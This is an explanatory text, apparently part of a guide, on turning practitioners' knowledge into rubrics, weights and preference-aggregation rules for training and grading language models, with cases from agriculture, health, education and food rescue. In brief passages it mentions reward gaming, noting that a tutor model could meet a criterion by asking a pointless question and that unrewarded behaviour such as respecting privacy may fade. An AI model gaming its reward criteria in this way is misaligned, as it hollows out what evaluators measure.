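The experts found it harder to design criteria than the developers had expected. They kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria another model would use to grade it. One said they had to remind themselves which of the two they were evaluating. Seeing sample scores with the grader's explanations made the idea clearer. Another expert wanted more time to connect the criteria with experience, and suggested sending out the criteria before the session.

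When the experts disagreed with the grader's scores, they clarified the wording and adjusted the scales. But they could not rerun the grader during the session to test their changes, and they made only minor edits. The draft may also have constrained them, as examples did in Bond and colleagues' experiments.

The developers also needed examples of experts giving advice, not just their opinions. Recording real consultations would have threatened lecturers' trust, so they built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and the expert typed advice. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 conversations this way, but fatigue was a problem. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat, and thought speaking would be easier than typing.

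Grading was more work for the experts, who had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason for each. The developers soon took over, thinking that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. A team that does this should first grade a few dozen conversations that an expert has already graded, and check how often its grades match the expert's.

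The developers also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if nearly every reply got a perfect score on it. This is a sensible rule for telling two models apart but a bad one for training, because a model that respects a lecturer's privacy today may stop doing so once nothing rewards it.

Some experts worried about who would own their contributions. One spoke of giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that they said was trying to take their job. The team later modelled 1,000 synthetic conversations on the real ones and trained the chatbot on those. After that, it was hard to trace a piece of advice to the person who gave it. Experts said they were comfortable because colleagues ran the project, and would have been less comfortable with a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend written terms that limit where an organisation may use the material, and regular reviews in which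 experts can correct the synthetic examples.

The study covers one team and does not measure whether the final criteria were better than the developers' draft, so it is mainly useful as a warning about the practical problems.

### Learning criteria from comments and grades

Practitioners who never write a rubric may still leave plenty of evidence of their standards, such as a head teacher's comments on reports or a supervisor's markup on drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover a reviewer's criteria from such comments in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*.

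1. A language model reads passages that a reviewer has marked, along with the comments on them, and drafts a rubric. Each criterion says when to comment, what to say and how it differs from similar criteria.
2. Using this rubric, a model predicts what the reviewer said about each passage, and notes which criteria it used.
3. A grader compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any difference.
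4. A model revises the criteria that led to bad predictions. The process repeats for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the rubric that does best on comments held back for this purpose.

One research proposal reviewer's rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The first version covered missing citations and vague methods. The additions included a criterion on literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for praising good work.

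The table shows how closely the predicted comments matched the reference comments, on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Task | Source of the comments | No rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | A human reviewer | 3.00 | 3.42 |
| Essays | Human reviewers | 7.98 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | A model, from HealthBench criteria | 6.62 | 7.31 |
| Cybersecurity | A model, from experts' criteria | 1.18 | 7.43 |
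| Education | A model, from experts' criteria | 1.37 | 3.95 |
| Average of all nine tasks | Mostly a model | 2.90 | 4.93 |

The average gain across the nine tasks is about 2 points, but only about 0.6 on the two where people wrote the comments. In the other seven, a model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a consistent set of criteria to find. A human reviewer may be less consistent, commenting on one weak citation but letting the next one pass because they are tired.

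For six of the tasks, Yoshida and colleagues compared the learned rubrics with the experts' original ones. Recall measures how much of the experts' rubric the learned one covers, and precision measures how well it avoids criteria that do not belong. Refining the first draft raised recall by an average of 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered precision by 0.19. In health, recall rose by 3.80. In education, recall did not change and precision fell by 0.72. A language model gave all these scores, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that someone should check them against human judgement.

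The method also starts from passages the reviewer has already marked, so it captures what she would say about a sentence but not why she noticed it. Deciding where to look may be the larger part of her skill.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard build a rubric from experts' grades and the reasons for them. Their system rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the documents answer the question, and explain each grade. The explanations are turned into four weighted criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps names and numbers, is more specific, and is well formed. During training, a grader scores each criterion from 0 to 2. The final reward combines the weighted score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

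Before training, Bansal and colleagues check that the grader agrees with the experts' grades and prefers good rewrites to copies of the question. They describe the experts' grades as held out, but take them from the same sample that produced the criteria. Any team should run these checks, but on examples it did not use to write the criteria.

The combined reward gave rewrites different scores in 44 per cent of groups, compared with 6.5 per cent for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model had far more to learn from. The combined reward also improved the share of answers found in the first three documents by up to 6 per cent over pass-or-fail rewards, but the comparison does not separate the experts' contribution from the effect of a finer scale. The experiment used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones, and a program can check whether a search found the answer, so the results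 are weak evidence for tasks in which only a practitioner can tell good from bad.

### Why criteria change once people see answers

Someone who writes a rubric before reading any answers has to guess how the answers will go wrong. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading usually leads them to revise those criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024).

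Suppose Esther writes that an answer should give the dose of fertiliser. The first ten answers give it in kilograms per hectare, and she passes them. Then she imagines the widow trying to follow one. The widow has no scales and measures fertiliser with a bottle cap, one capful per plant. Esther changes the criterion to "gives the dose in a measure the farmer has at home", and all ten answers now fail. She did not think of this earlier because no extension worker she knows would talk to a farmer in kilograms per hectare.

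A reviewer's scores can also change because she is tired. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a review queue in which a reviewer has already scored one in ten answers. A different score the second time shows that standards have changed, and the team can then ask why. If the reviewer gives a reason that applies to other answers, the criterion should probably change. If she can't give one, she may be tired and need a break.

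Criteria drift affects the order in which a team should work.

1. Collect real questions and have two or three different models answer them, so that practitioners see several kinds of failure.
2. Have practitioners grade about 30 answers without a rubric and give a reason for each grade.
3. Write criteria from the reasons. Run the grader while the practitioners are still in the room, so that they can see what each change of wording does.
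4. Grade a new batch. Whenever a criterion changes, grade the earlier answers again.
5. When a new batch brings no important changes, fix the rubric, give it a date and test it on answers that nobody has seen.
6. Look at fresh answers again after training, because the new model will make different mistakes.

The university team did this partly in reverse, since its experts saw a finished draft of the rubric before they saw the chatbot's replies. Many teams will be tempted to do the same because a rubric seems like something to settle before the work begins. A team that changes its rubric during training should not compare scores from before and after the change.

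### Facts for farm advice

The non-profit Digital Green runs FarmerChat, which has answered more than 1.5 million questions from farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Singh and colleagues, who work there, used experts' corrections to train and test models, and in effect gave each question a rubric made of facts.

They began with real questions, giving priority to the roughly one-fifth of question types that make up 70 per cent of all questions. Reviewers with 5 to 10 years' experience, including extension officers and farmer trainers, then corrected a model's answers. They added details such as locally approved pesticides and the planting calendar for Bihar, the Indian state the study focuses on. Two reviewers separately scored a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled disagreements. Where organic and chemical methods were both reasonable, the team kept both.

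A language model split the 11,966 approved answers into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer. One is that a farmer should apply the first 60 kilograms of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice.

The researchers trained models to list the facts that answer a question, and a second model turned the list into friendly advice with safety precautions. To test a model, they split its answer into facts and measured recall (the share of the facts on the experts' list that the answer covered) and precision (the share of the answer's facts that were on the experts' list).

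| Model | Recall before training | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 51.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 50.3% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 84.3% |

All three models are now old, but the results show how the two measures trade off. Llama had high precision because it said very little. After training, the GPT models said more, so they covered more of the experts' facts but also added more that were not on the list. Singh and colleagues accept this because they think leaving out a dose or a precaution is more dangerous than adding something slightly imprecise. An extra fact may be true, but it could also be a wrong dose, so they checked separately for contradictions. In 200 questions about pesticides, the contradiction rate fell from 3.2 to 1.4 per cent, or from about six contradictions to three,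 which is too few to be sure of an improvement.

Four agronomists compared answers from GPT-4o Mini before and after training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's answer for 203 of 308 questions. Only one agronomist judged each question, and ties were not allowed.

The expert-checked answers also did better than a larger mixture. When the researchers trained the model on 62,000 examples, many of them synthetic, recall fell to 23.6 per cent, lower than with no training. With 130,000 examples, it recovered to 43.8 per cent. For a district service with a few thousand well-checked answers, padding them out may not improve results.

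### What the facts leave out of an extension worker's judgement

The facts cover much of what a farmer would otherwise have to look up, including which product to use, how much, when and how. Reviewers agreed on more than 90 per cent of quantities such as doses. They agreed less on matters that depend on local conditions or a choice of method, and the models also did worse on these. On a combined measure of recall and precision, the trained GPT-4o Mini scored 61 per cent on irrigation but 45 per cent on when to harvest. Singh and colleagues explain that the right time to harvest depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which is hard to express as a fixed fact.

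Splitting an answer into facts also loses the connections between them. In one of their examples, advice to spray neem oil against aphids becomes four facts about the dose, time of day, interval and growth stage. An answer that gave the right dose and interval for the wrong stage would still earn most of the credit. The nurses who looked for bowel disease in newborns relied on combinations of signs for a similar reason.

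The instructions for extracting facts exclude opinions, greetings and disclaimers such as advice to consult an expert. This keeps empty phrases from counting as knowledge, but an extension worker's skill includes knowing when to send a farmer to someone else and asking a question before giving advice. A system that asked the widow whether she had a sealed grain store would recall none of the golden facts, while one that confidently recommended planting hybrid maize on her whole field might recall nearly all of them.

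The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative ran into the same problem in a different way. The Gates Foundation funded five groups, including the one behind FarmerChat, to build AI advice services in Kenya and Bihar between 2023 and 2025. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from the initiative.

Agronomists working with the initiative assembled 114 questions and wrote model answers. They struggled to write nontrivial questions that had the same right answer for every farm. The answer usually depended on what the farmer had grown before, how much fertiliser she had already used, and what she could buy or afford. A rubric can handle some of this with conditions, such as "if the farmer has not said what she grew last season, asks her". But someone has to know which conditions matter, and the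 grader needs to see what the farmer said.

The agronomists rated several language models' answers highly, with no statistically significant differences between the models. A grader gave roughly similar ratings overall, but its scores had only a low to medium correlation with the agronomists'. Collis and colleagues conclude that a grader can give a broad assessment but is too imprecise for finer differences. Much of Esther's knowledge is about these finer differences.

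A survey of farmers revealed another omission. Satisfaction was high among the more than 800 users surveyed, but half of those who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs. Advice can match every golden fact and still be useless to a farmer who cannot afford the fertiliser. The survey probably understates this problem, since 30 per cent of respondents had a university degree or similar qualification.

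A rubric can also miss mistakes that happen before the model answers. One service misheard the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" and translated the question as one about mosquitoes. A grader that saw only the translation could have given full marks to good advice about mosquitoes. Practitioners should therefore review some conversations in the farmer's own words.

Finally, the facts go out of date. Singh and colleagues say that pesticide approvals and resistance change within one to three years, and the AIEP groups found that they had to keep checking their material. Each fact should carry the date of its last check and the name of whoever is responsible for the next one.

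### Having a model play the expert

A team short of time or money may ask a language model to imagine what practitioners would say. Fu and colleagues tested a fairly sophisticated version of this. They had one model write criteria for each question in five separate roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model wrote about three to seven criteria and weighted each from 1 to 3. The researchers then removed exact duplicates and combined the rest.

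In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The ordinary rubric gives points for listing all the companies, while the combined rubric gives points for admitting that this is impractical and setting limits, which is much closer to what a sensible adviser would do.

The roles also helped in general. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the combined rubrics picked the right answer in 51 per cent of cases on one benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for a rubric written in a single voice. Five rubrics written in the same voice reached only 44 per cent, so having more criteria explains only part of the gain. Used alone, the subject expert was the weakest of the five roles on that benchmark, at 33 per cent, but was close to the best on another.

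The most relevant result comes from HealthBench's difficult cases, where physicians wrote the criteria. Qwen2.5-3B scored 25.6 per cent before training, 28.7 after training on the best single-voice rubrics and 32.1 after training on the combined ones. The simulated experts must therefore have asked for some of what real doctors want. However, the trained model still lost about two thirds of the available marks, and a small, weak model is easy to improve. Fu and colleagues did not compare the simulated criteria with the physicians' to see which ones were missing.

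Doctors have written a great deal about what good medical advice contains, and language models are trained on much of it. A model playing an agronomist for an agricultural extension service would probably mention grain storage and labour, which appear in textbooks, but not that the only shop in the district has stopped stocking a certain fertiliser.

The shortcut is still useful after practitioners have written and extended their own lists. The team can then show them the simulated criteria and ask which ones they would keep. If they keep many, the interviews missed a lot that was easy to find. The criteria that only practitioners produced are a rough measure of what the team would have missed by relying on the model alone.

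### From a teacher's remark to a criterion

Ruth, a hypothetical teacher, reads an AI mathematics tutor's replies to pupils who have made mistakes and says, "It jumps in too fast." No grader could apply that comment, so the developer gives her ten replies and asks which ones jump in too fast.

She picks four of the ten replies. Three of them show a step of the solution before the pupil has explained how they got their answer, and the fourth asks the pupil three questions at once. She does not pick a reply that sets out the whole method, because that pupil had already tried twice and written "i give up". The developer drafts a criterion and changes it as they test it on the ten replies.

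| Draft | Result |
|---|---|
| Does not help too early | Ruth and the grader disagree about what "early" means |
| Does not give the answer in the first reply | Passes a reply that gives every step except the last |
| Asks one question about the pupil's own working before showing any step, unless she has already tried twice | Matches Ruth's choice on all ten replies |

The last draft is good enough to try on new replies, but it leaves out a good deal. "Tried twice" replaces Ruth's sense of when a child has had enough. In her classroom, she would help a discouraged pupil after one attempt and leave a stubborn one alone for five, judging by the child's face and whether the pencil was still moving. The criterion also doesn't cover tone. "How did you get that?" can sound friendly, or it can make a nervous child think she is wrong again. A model could also satisfy the criterion with a pointless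 question, and training tends to encourage this kind of gaming.

The developer keeps Ruth's remark and her ten sorted replies in the same file as the criterion. If a later version of the tutor starts asking every pupil the same question before helping, whoever revises the rubric can see what Ruth was complaining about.

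## Weighting the considerations and handling disagreement

The rubric for maize advice gave 3 points for a safe dose of fertiliser and 2 for a product on sale in the district. A team needs a way to set such weights and to handle cases where two good practitioners would choose different ones. It should first work out how much each consideration counts for one person, because until then it cannot tell whether two people really disagree.

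### Why importance ratings mislead

Many teams ask practitioners to rate the importance of each consideration from 1 to 10. Suppose a manager in a phone programme like ARMMAN's is comparing schedules for her callers, and she gives 10 to reaching high-risk women and 5 to sparing her staff evening work. If every schedule reaches between 295 and 300 high-risk women, that consideration should hardly affect her choice. The evening work might matter more if one schedule needs ten evening shifts a month from each caller and another needs none.

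A practitioner's ratings show how much she cares about each consideration in general. A weight has to show how much of one consideration she would give up for a certain amount of another, which she cannot say without knowing the amounts. People also tend to rate nearly everything highly when they helped write the list, so the weights come out almost equal without anyone intending it.

### Swing weighting

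Swing weighting avoids this by attaching each weight to a specific change. In the invented example below, the team first writes down the worst and best figures that a realistic schedule could produce.

| Consideration | Worst | Best | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk women called each week | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Women still listening after three months | 60% | 80% | 64% | 78% |
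| Evening shifts per caller each month | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The manager imagines a schedule with the worst figure in every row, then chooses the one figure she would most want to move from worst to best. She chooses the calls to high-risk women, and that swing gets 100 points. By comparison, she thinks raising listening from 60 to 80 per cent is worth 80 points and ending evening shifts is worth 20. Dividing each score by their total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

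Each plan gets a score on each consideration, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Plan A scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 on the three considerations, and plan B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8.

- Plan A: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.63
- Plan B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.69

Plan B wins by 0.06. Now suppose the programme may hire more callers, so the team raises the best figure in the first row from 300 to 500, which doubles the range. Plan A's figure of 300 women now scores 0.5, and plan B's 200 scores 0.25. If the team keeps the old weights, A's total falls to 0.38 and B's to 0.565, so B's lead grows to about 0.19, although neither plan has changed.

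The mistake is to treat a swing from 100 to 500 as worth no more than a swing from 100 to 300. When the team asks again, the manager may say the larger swing is worth twice as much. The points are then 200, 80 and 20, which gives A a score of 0.42 and B a score of 0.46. B still leads by 12 of her points.

Keeping the old weights instead of asking again can also change which plan wins. A plan C that scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the original ranges would beat B by 0.75 to 0.69. With the longer range and the old weights, C would lose to B by 0.50 to 0.565.

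The manager's points are less exact than they look. If she had given the second swing 60 points instead of 80, plan A would have won by 0.68 to 0.67. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) gives each weight a range, because different ways of asking can produce different weights for the same person. In the paper's example, a rescue robot must balance a short route against the risk of passing fires, and it may take any action that keeps distance and risk within the limits those ranges imply.

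A team can use this idea by asking the manager for the lowest and highest number of points she considers reasonable for each swing. If the same plan wins across these ranges, nobody needs to argue about the exact weights. If the winner changes, as it does here, she should compare the two plans directly and choose.

Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a gain on one consideration is worth the same regardless of how the others score. This assumption would fail for signs of illness that matter only in combination. If no gain elsewhere should make up for a loss on one consideration, that consideration needs a minimum score instead of a weight.

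### Choosing between whole outcomes

Many people find it easier to choose between two complete plans than to put numbers on swings. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, infer the weights from such choices. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person will prefer B to A:

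P(B over A) = e^u(B) ÷ (e^u(B) + e^u(A))

Here *u* is a plan's value to that person, which Defresne and colleagues take to be the weighted sum of the plan's scores. If two plans have equal value, the probability of choosing either one is 50 per cent. If the manager would choose B three times out of four, B's value exceeds A's by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The model therefore predicts that people will contradict themselves more often when two plans are close in value than when one is clearly better.

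A program starts with a guess at the weights and corrects it after each choice. It changes each weight in proportion to how much better the chosen plan scored on that consideration, multiplied by the probability it had given the other plan. When the manager picks B over A, the weight on high-risk women falls because B scores 0.5 less there, and the weights on listening and evening shifts rise because B scores 0.7 and 0.3 more. If the program had given B a 90 per cent chance of being chosen, these changes are a fifth as large as they would be at 50 per cent. Developers use the same model to train language models on people's choices between answers.

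Practitioners have little time, so it matters which pairs of solutions they compare. Defresne and colleagues fit several sets of weights at once and look for promising solutions that those sets score differently. They also take the two solutions from different clusters, since the program learns almost nothing from a choice between near-identical ones.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of well-chosen questions with real people. The researchers asked online workers to imagine being hospital staff in May 2020, deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical-care beds. They used British data to simulate 25 policies that ranked patients by age and time spent waiting. For each policy, participants saw the life-years saved, the overall chance of survival, and the chances of surviving and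 of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Every option they compared was therefore one that a rule had produced in the simulation, rather than a combination of results that might be impossible.

Each participant answered ten questions that an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers, and ten random ones. The algorithm keeps every set of weights that roughly fits the answers so far, rather than using Bradley-Terry. It then recommends the policy that scores best when each policy is judged by the weights least favourable to it. The researchers generated one recommendation from each set of ten answers and asked the participant to choose between the two.

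Of the 193 participants, 38 were indifferent. Among the other 155, 94 preferred the recommendation based on the chosen questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues report this as an improvement of 21 per cent, which is the difference between 60.6 and 39.4 per cent of those 155.

Better-chosen questions can get closer to what a person wants in the same number of answers. But the experiment is weak evidence about how hospitals should allocate beds, because about half of the participants did not work in healthcare and people spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, or less than 20 seconds per comparison. Adding more comparisons would not reveal a concern that the descriptions leave out. For example, someone who cares whether a patient has young children could not have shown it in this experiment.

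### Stated weights against actual choices

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people try both approaches on work they knew. The researchers spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations took part.

Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The descriptions gave facts such as the driving time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program learned weights from the answers, using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules by giving points to each fact.

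Fourteen of them then answered 50 new pairs. On average, the learned weights predicted 83 per cent of a person's answers and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned weights did better for ten people and worse for three. The test favours the learned weights because it uses the same kind of question that produced them. Many people had also built the learned model last, when their views were most settled.

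When Lee and colleagues asked the fifteen participants which model represented their beliefs better, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules although they matched only 76 per cent of his answers, compared with 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. He had a point, because a person's choices can include habits that he would reject if he noticed them. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, but decided when writing a rule that size should not count at all.

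A team can use this by showing a practitioner the cases where her rules conflict with her choices and asking whether she wants to change the rule or the choice. Lee and colleagues did this before asking people to pick a model.

In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained why stated weights often work poorly. He argued that people are good at choosing which variables matter and in which direction, but much worse at combining them. He reviewed studies of tasks such as predicting students' grades. Formulas that put the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally predicted better than experts with the same information. In his best-known example, how often a couple makes love minus how often they quarrel is a fair guide to how happy they are.

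This suggests that practitioners should decide what goes on the list and whether more of each thing is better or worse. An engineer can then fit the weights to past outcomes if good records exist, or infer them from practitioners' choices if not. Practitioners should see the resulting plans before anyone accepts the weights. If a team has neither records nor time for comparisons, equal weights on well-defined swings are a reasonable start.

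Dawes's finding is about predictions, though, which can be checked against outcomes, and no later event will show that evening shifts should have had a weight of 0.1. Equal weights also work best when the variables rise and fall together, as a student's test scores and past grades usually do, but the considerations in an objective often conflict. In the phone-call example, equal weights would rank plan B above plan C, by 0.73 to 0.67, while the manager's own weights rank C first.

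### Combining several people's answers

Averaging suits estimates, because one person's error may cancel another's. Suppose five health workers estimate what percentage of women will drop out of a programme this season, and answer 20, 22, 24, 25 and 60. The mean is about 30 and the median is 24. The size of the last answer doesn't affect the median, which is sensible if the health worker who gave it misread the question. But she may work in a district where families leave for the harvest, in which case her answer is the most useful of the five.

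The Delphi method gives each practitioner a chance to raise a consideration that the others may have missed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Everyone answers alone and gives a reason. A facilitator then sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and people may revise their own answers over two or three rounds. They can consider each point without knowing whether a senior doctor or a new recruit raised it. However, people may move towards the middle of the group's answers without having a reason to. A team should therefore keep the first-round answers and treat a change of mind as informative only if the person gave a reason for it.

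Another approach is to give more weight to people who have performed better. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers only the team knows. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true answer. An expert gets weight if her ranges contain the true answer about 90 per cent of the time and are narrow enough to be useful. An expert whose ranges contain it only 40 per cent of the time may get no weight, however senior she is.

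A health office could write ten test questions from its own records, such as how many women in a certain district answered a call in May. The questions have to resemble the ones the office wants answered, since someone may be skilled at one task and not at another. Cooke's weights cannot be used for questions about values, because there are no known answers to score people against.

When people have to choose among options, they can vote. Under the Borda rule, each person ranks the options, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with 3 points, ahead of a with 2 and c with 1.

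The result can depend on which options the organiser includes. If three people prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, then a wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose the organiser adds option c, which everyone ranks below b but b's two supporters rank above a. Now b wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

### A vote on where to send food

412 Food Rescue used to rely on a few dispatchers who matched donations to recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would have been fairer but meant longer drives, because donors tend to be in wealthier ones.

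Lee and colleagues had each participant's model rank the possible recipients for every donation, and combined the rankings with the Borda rule. All but one participant thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last, because they have no part in the work once the food leaves the building. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 per cent of the votes.

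The combined ranking, when applied to past donations, chose needier recipients than the human dispatchers had, without longer journeys. Participants said they trusted the algorithm and thought it fair. Because the comparison used historical records, it does not show whether volunteers would have accepted the drives the algorithm proposed.

The votes were weighted, but the people who eat the food, who had the most at stake, did not have one. The researchers explain that these people usually do not know how the food reaches them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Nearly all the participants were white, and everyone who answered a question about education had at least attended college.

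In this design, the dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations with the average rank that each group of participants gave them, a feature other teams could easily copy. If volunteers rank an organisation near the bottom and staff rank it near the top, the dispatcher can see that disagreement before deciding, whereas a single combined score would have hidden it.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for people to govern an algorithm democratically. It counts work by Lee and colleagues among these methods. As the title suggests, people may object to all the options they are given. A vote between recipients gives nobody a way to say that the service should collect different food, or that a person should make the match.

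### The rule for combining is also a choice

A single manager can face the same problem if she wants two things at once. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, studied requests such as favouring both older women and low-income women in a programme like ARMMAN's. When a language model both wrote and picked the reward function, as in Behari and colleagues' system, its choices were hard to predict. Some choices strongly helped one group and harmed the other, even though another available function would have been better for both.

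In their Social Choice Language Model, a language model still writes the reward functions, 20 for each request in their experiments, but a separate program chooses among them. The program simulates the calls that each function would lead to, scores the results for each part of the request, and applies a rule that the user has selected. The table shows three such rules applied to invented scores.

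| Reward function | Gain for older women | Gain for low-income women | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule picks P, which has the largest sum of gains. The Nash rule picks Q, which has the largest product. The egalitarian rule picks R, which gives the most to whichever group gains less. All three rules maximise the generalised mean, ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ) ÷ 2)^(1/p), where s₁ and s₂ are the two gains, but they use different values of p. Setting p to 1 gives the utilitarian rule. Lowering p gives the smaller gain more weight, leading to the Nash rule as p approaches 0 and the egalitarian rule as p approaches minus infinity.

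Verma and colleagues tested the system in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The women's ages, incomes and education came from ARMMAN's data, but the researchers generated the effects of the calls artificially. Under each of the three rules, the favoured groups gained more in total than under Behari and colleagues' system, and the group that gained less also did better.

In a further test, they asked both systems to avoid side effects, such as taking calls away from well-educated women when the request mentioned only income. The table gives the results, where larger gains and smaller side effects are better.

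| System | Request | Total gain for favoured groups | Side effects on other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behari and colleagues' | Favour the groups | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Behari and colleagues' | The same, and avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | Favour the groups | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model | The same, and avoid side effects | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Adding the instruction to the language model's prompt removed the gain and barely reduced the side effects. Scoring side effects as a separate aim cut them by two thirds, and the total gain rose from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent. That rise is surprising, since the system had one more aim to satisfy, and may be partly chance.

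The final choice depends on how accurate the scores are. Verma and colleagues prove that if each score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen function loses no more than 1 − α² of the best achievable result. If α is 0.9, the loss is at most 19 per cent. The proof does not help if the scores measure the wrong thing.

In these experiments, the "voters" are the parts of one request, not people. The researchers say the system could easily handle requests from several users, but they did not test this. The manager also has to choose the rule, and she cannot use the mathematics to decide whether to prefer P, Q or R. Making that choice knowingly is still an improvement, since it would otherwise be left to the language model, with no stated rule.

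### Inspectors and clinicians who disagreed

The food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60 per cent of the time were taking part in a randomised trial, which Ho describes in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). The health department for Seattle and King County assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored each kitchen separately and then discussed their differences. The department used the results to find the most confusing parts of the code, which it went over in weekly meetings.

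The inspectors had differed on both the meaning of the code and the size of the risks. In one restaurant, two of them watched the same salad dressing being made with raw eggs and could not agree on whether it was a violation. One said they had thought they knew the code until they compared notes.

Ho then analysed more than 28,000 inspections that the staff did alone. Peer review raised the number of violations they recorded by 17 to 19 per cent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely recorded any, so the group became more consistent. King County kept the practice. But a group can become more consistent by adopting the same mistake, and the trial does not show that the stricter inspectors were right or that fewer customers fell ill.

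Peer review also elicited tacit knowledge. Ho describes Ray Solis, an inspector for 18 years, who used to ask delicatessen managers to take apart their meat slicers. A slicer can look spotless but be dirty inside, and one like that had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. Three colleagues reported learning from him.

Clinicians disagree about language models' answers too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, a level OpenAI calls fair.

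How good agreement of 71 to 77 per cent is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. If half of the responses were desirable, two clinicians guessing at random in those proportions would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 71 to 77 per cent would be a clear improvement. If 80 per cent were desirable, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent would be barely better than guessing. OpenAI does not give the proportion of desirable responses. A team that reports agreement should report this proportion too.

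OpenAI also reports that its newest model complied with the desired behaviour in 91 to 97 per cent of automated tests, depending on the subject. The tests used different conversations from the ones clinicians rated, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The tests measure agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines, and a model could follow these almost perfectly while giving answers that a quarter of clinicians would object to. Training a model to raise its score from 95 to 99 per cent may do no more than teach it one side of a professional dispute.

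### Finding out why people disagree

Before combining conflicting answers, a team should find out what produced them. It can do this with a few dozen cases.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each person some of the same cases a few weeks later | She contradicts herself | Error | Clarify the wording, average several judgements or have pairs review cases together |
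| Give both people all the facts about a case | They now agree | Each had assumed the conditions in her own district | Put the condition into the objective |
| Ask both what each option would lead to | Their predictions differ | A dispute about facts | Check records or run a trial |
| Ask both what each option would lead to | Their predictions match, but they still choose differently | A conflict of values | Have someone with the authority to decide do so openly |

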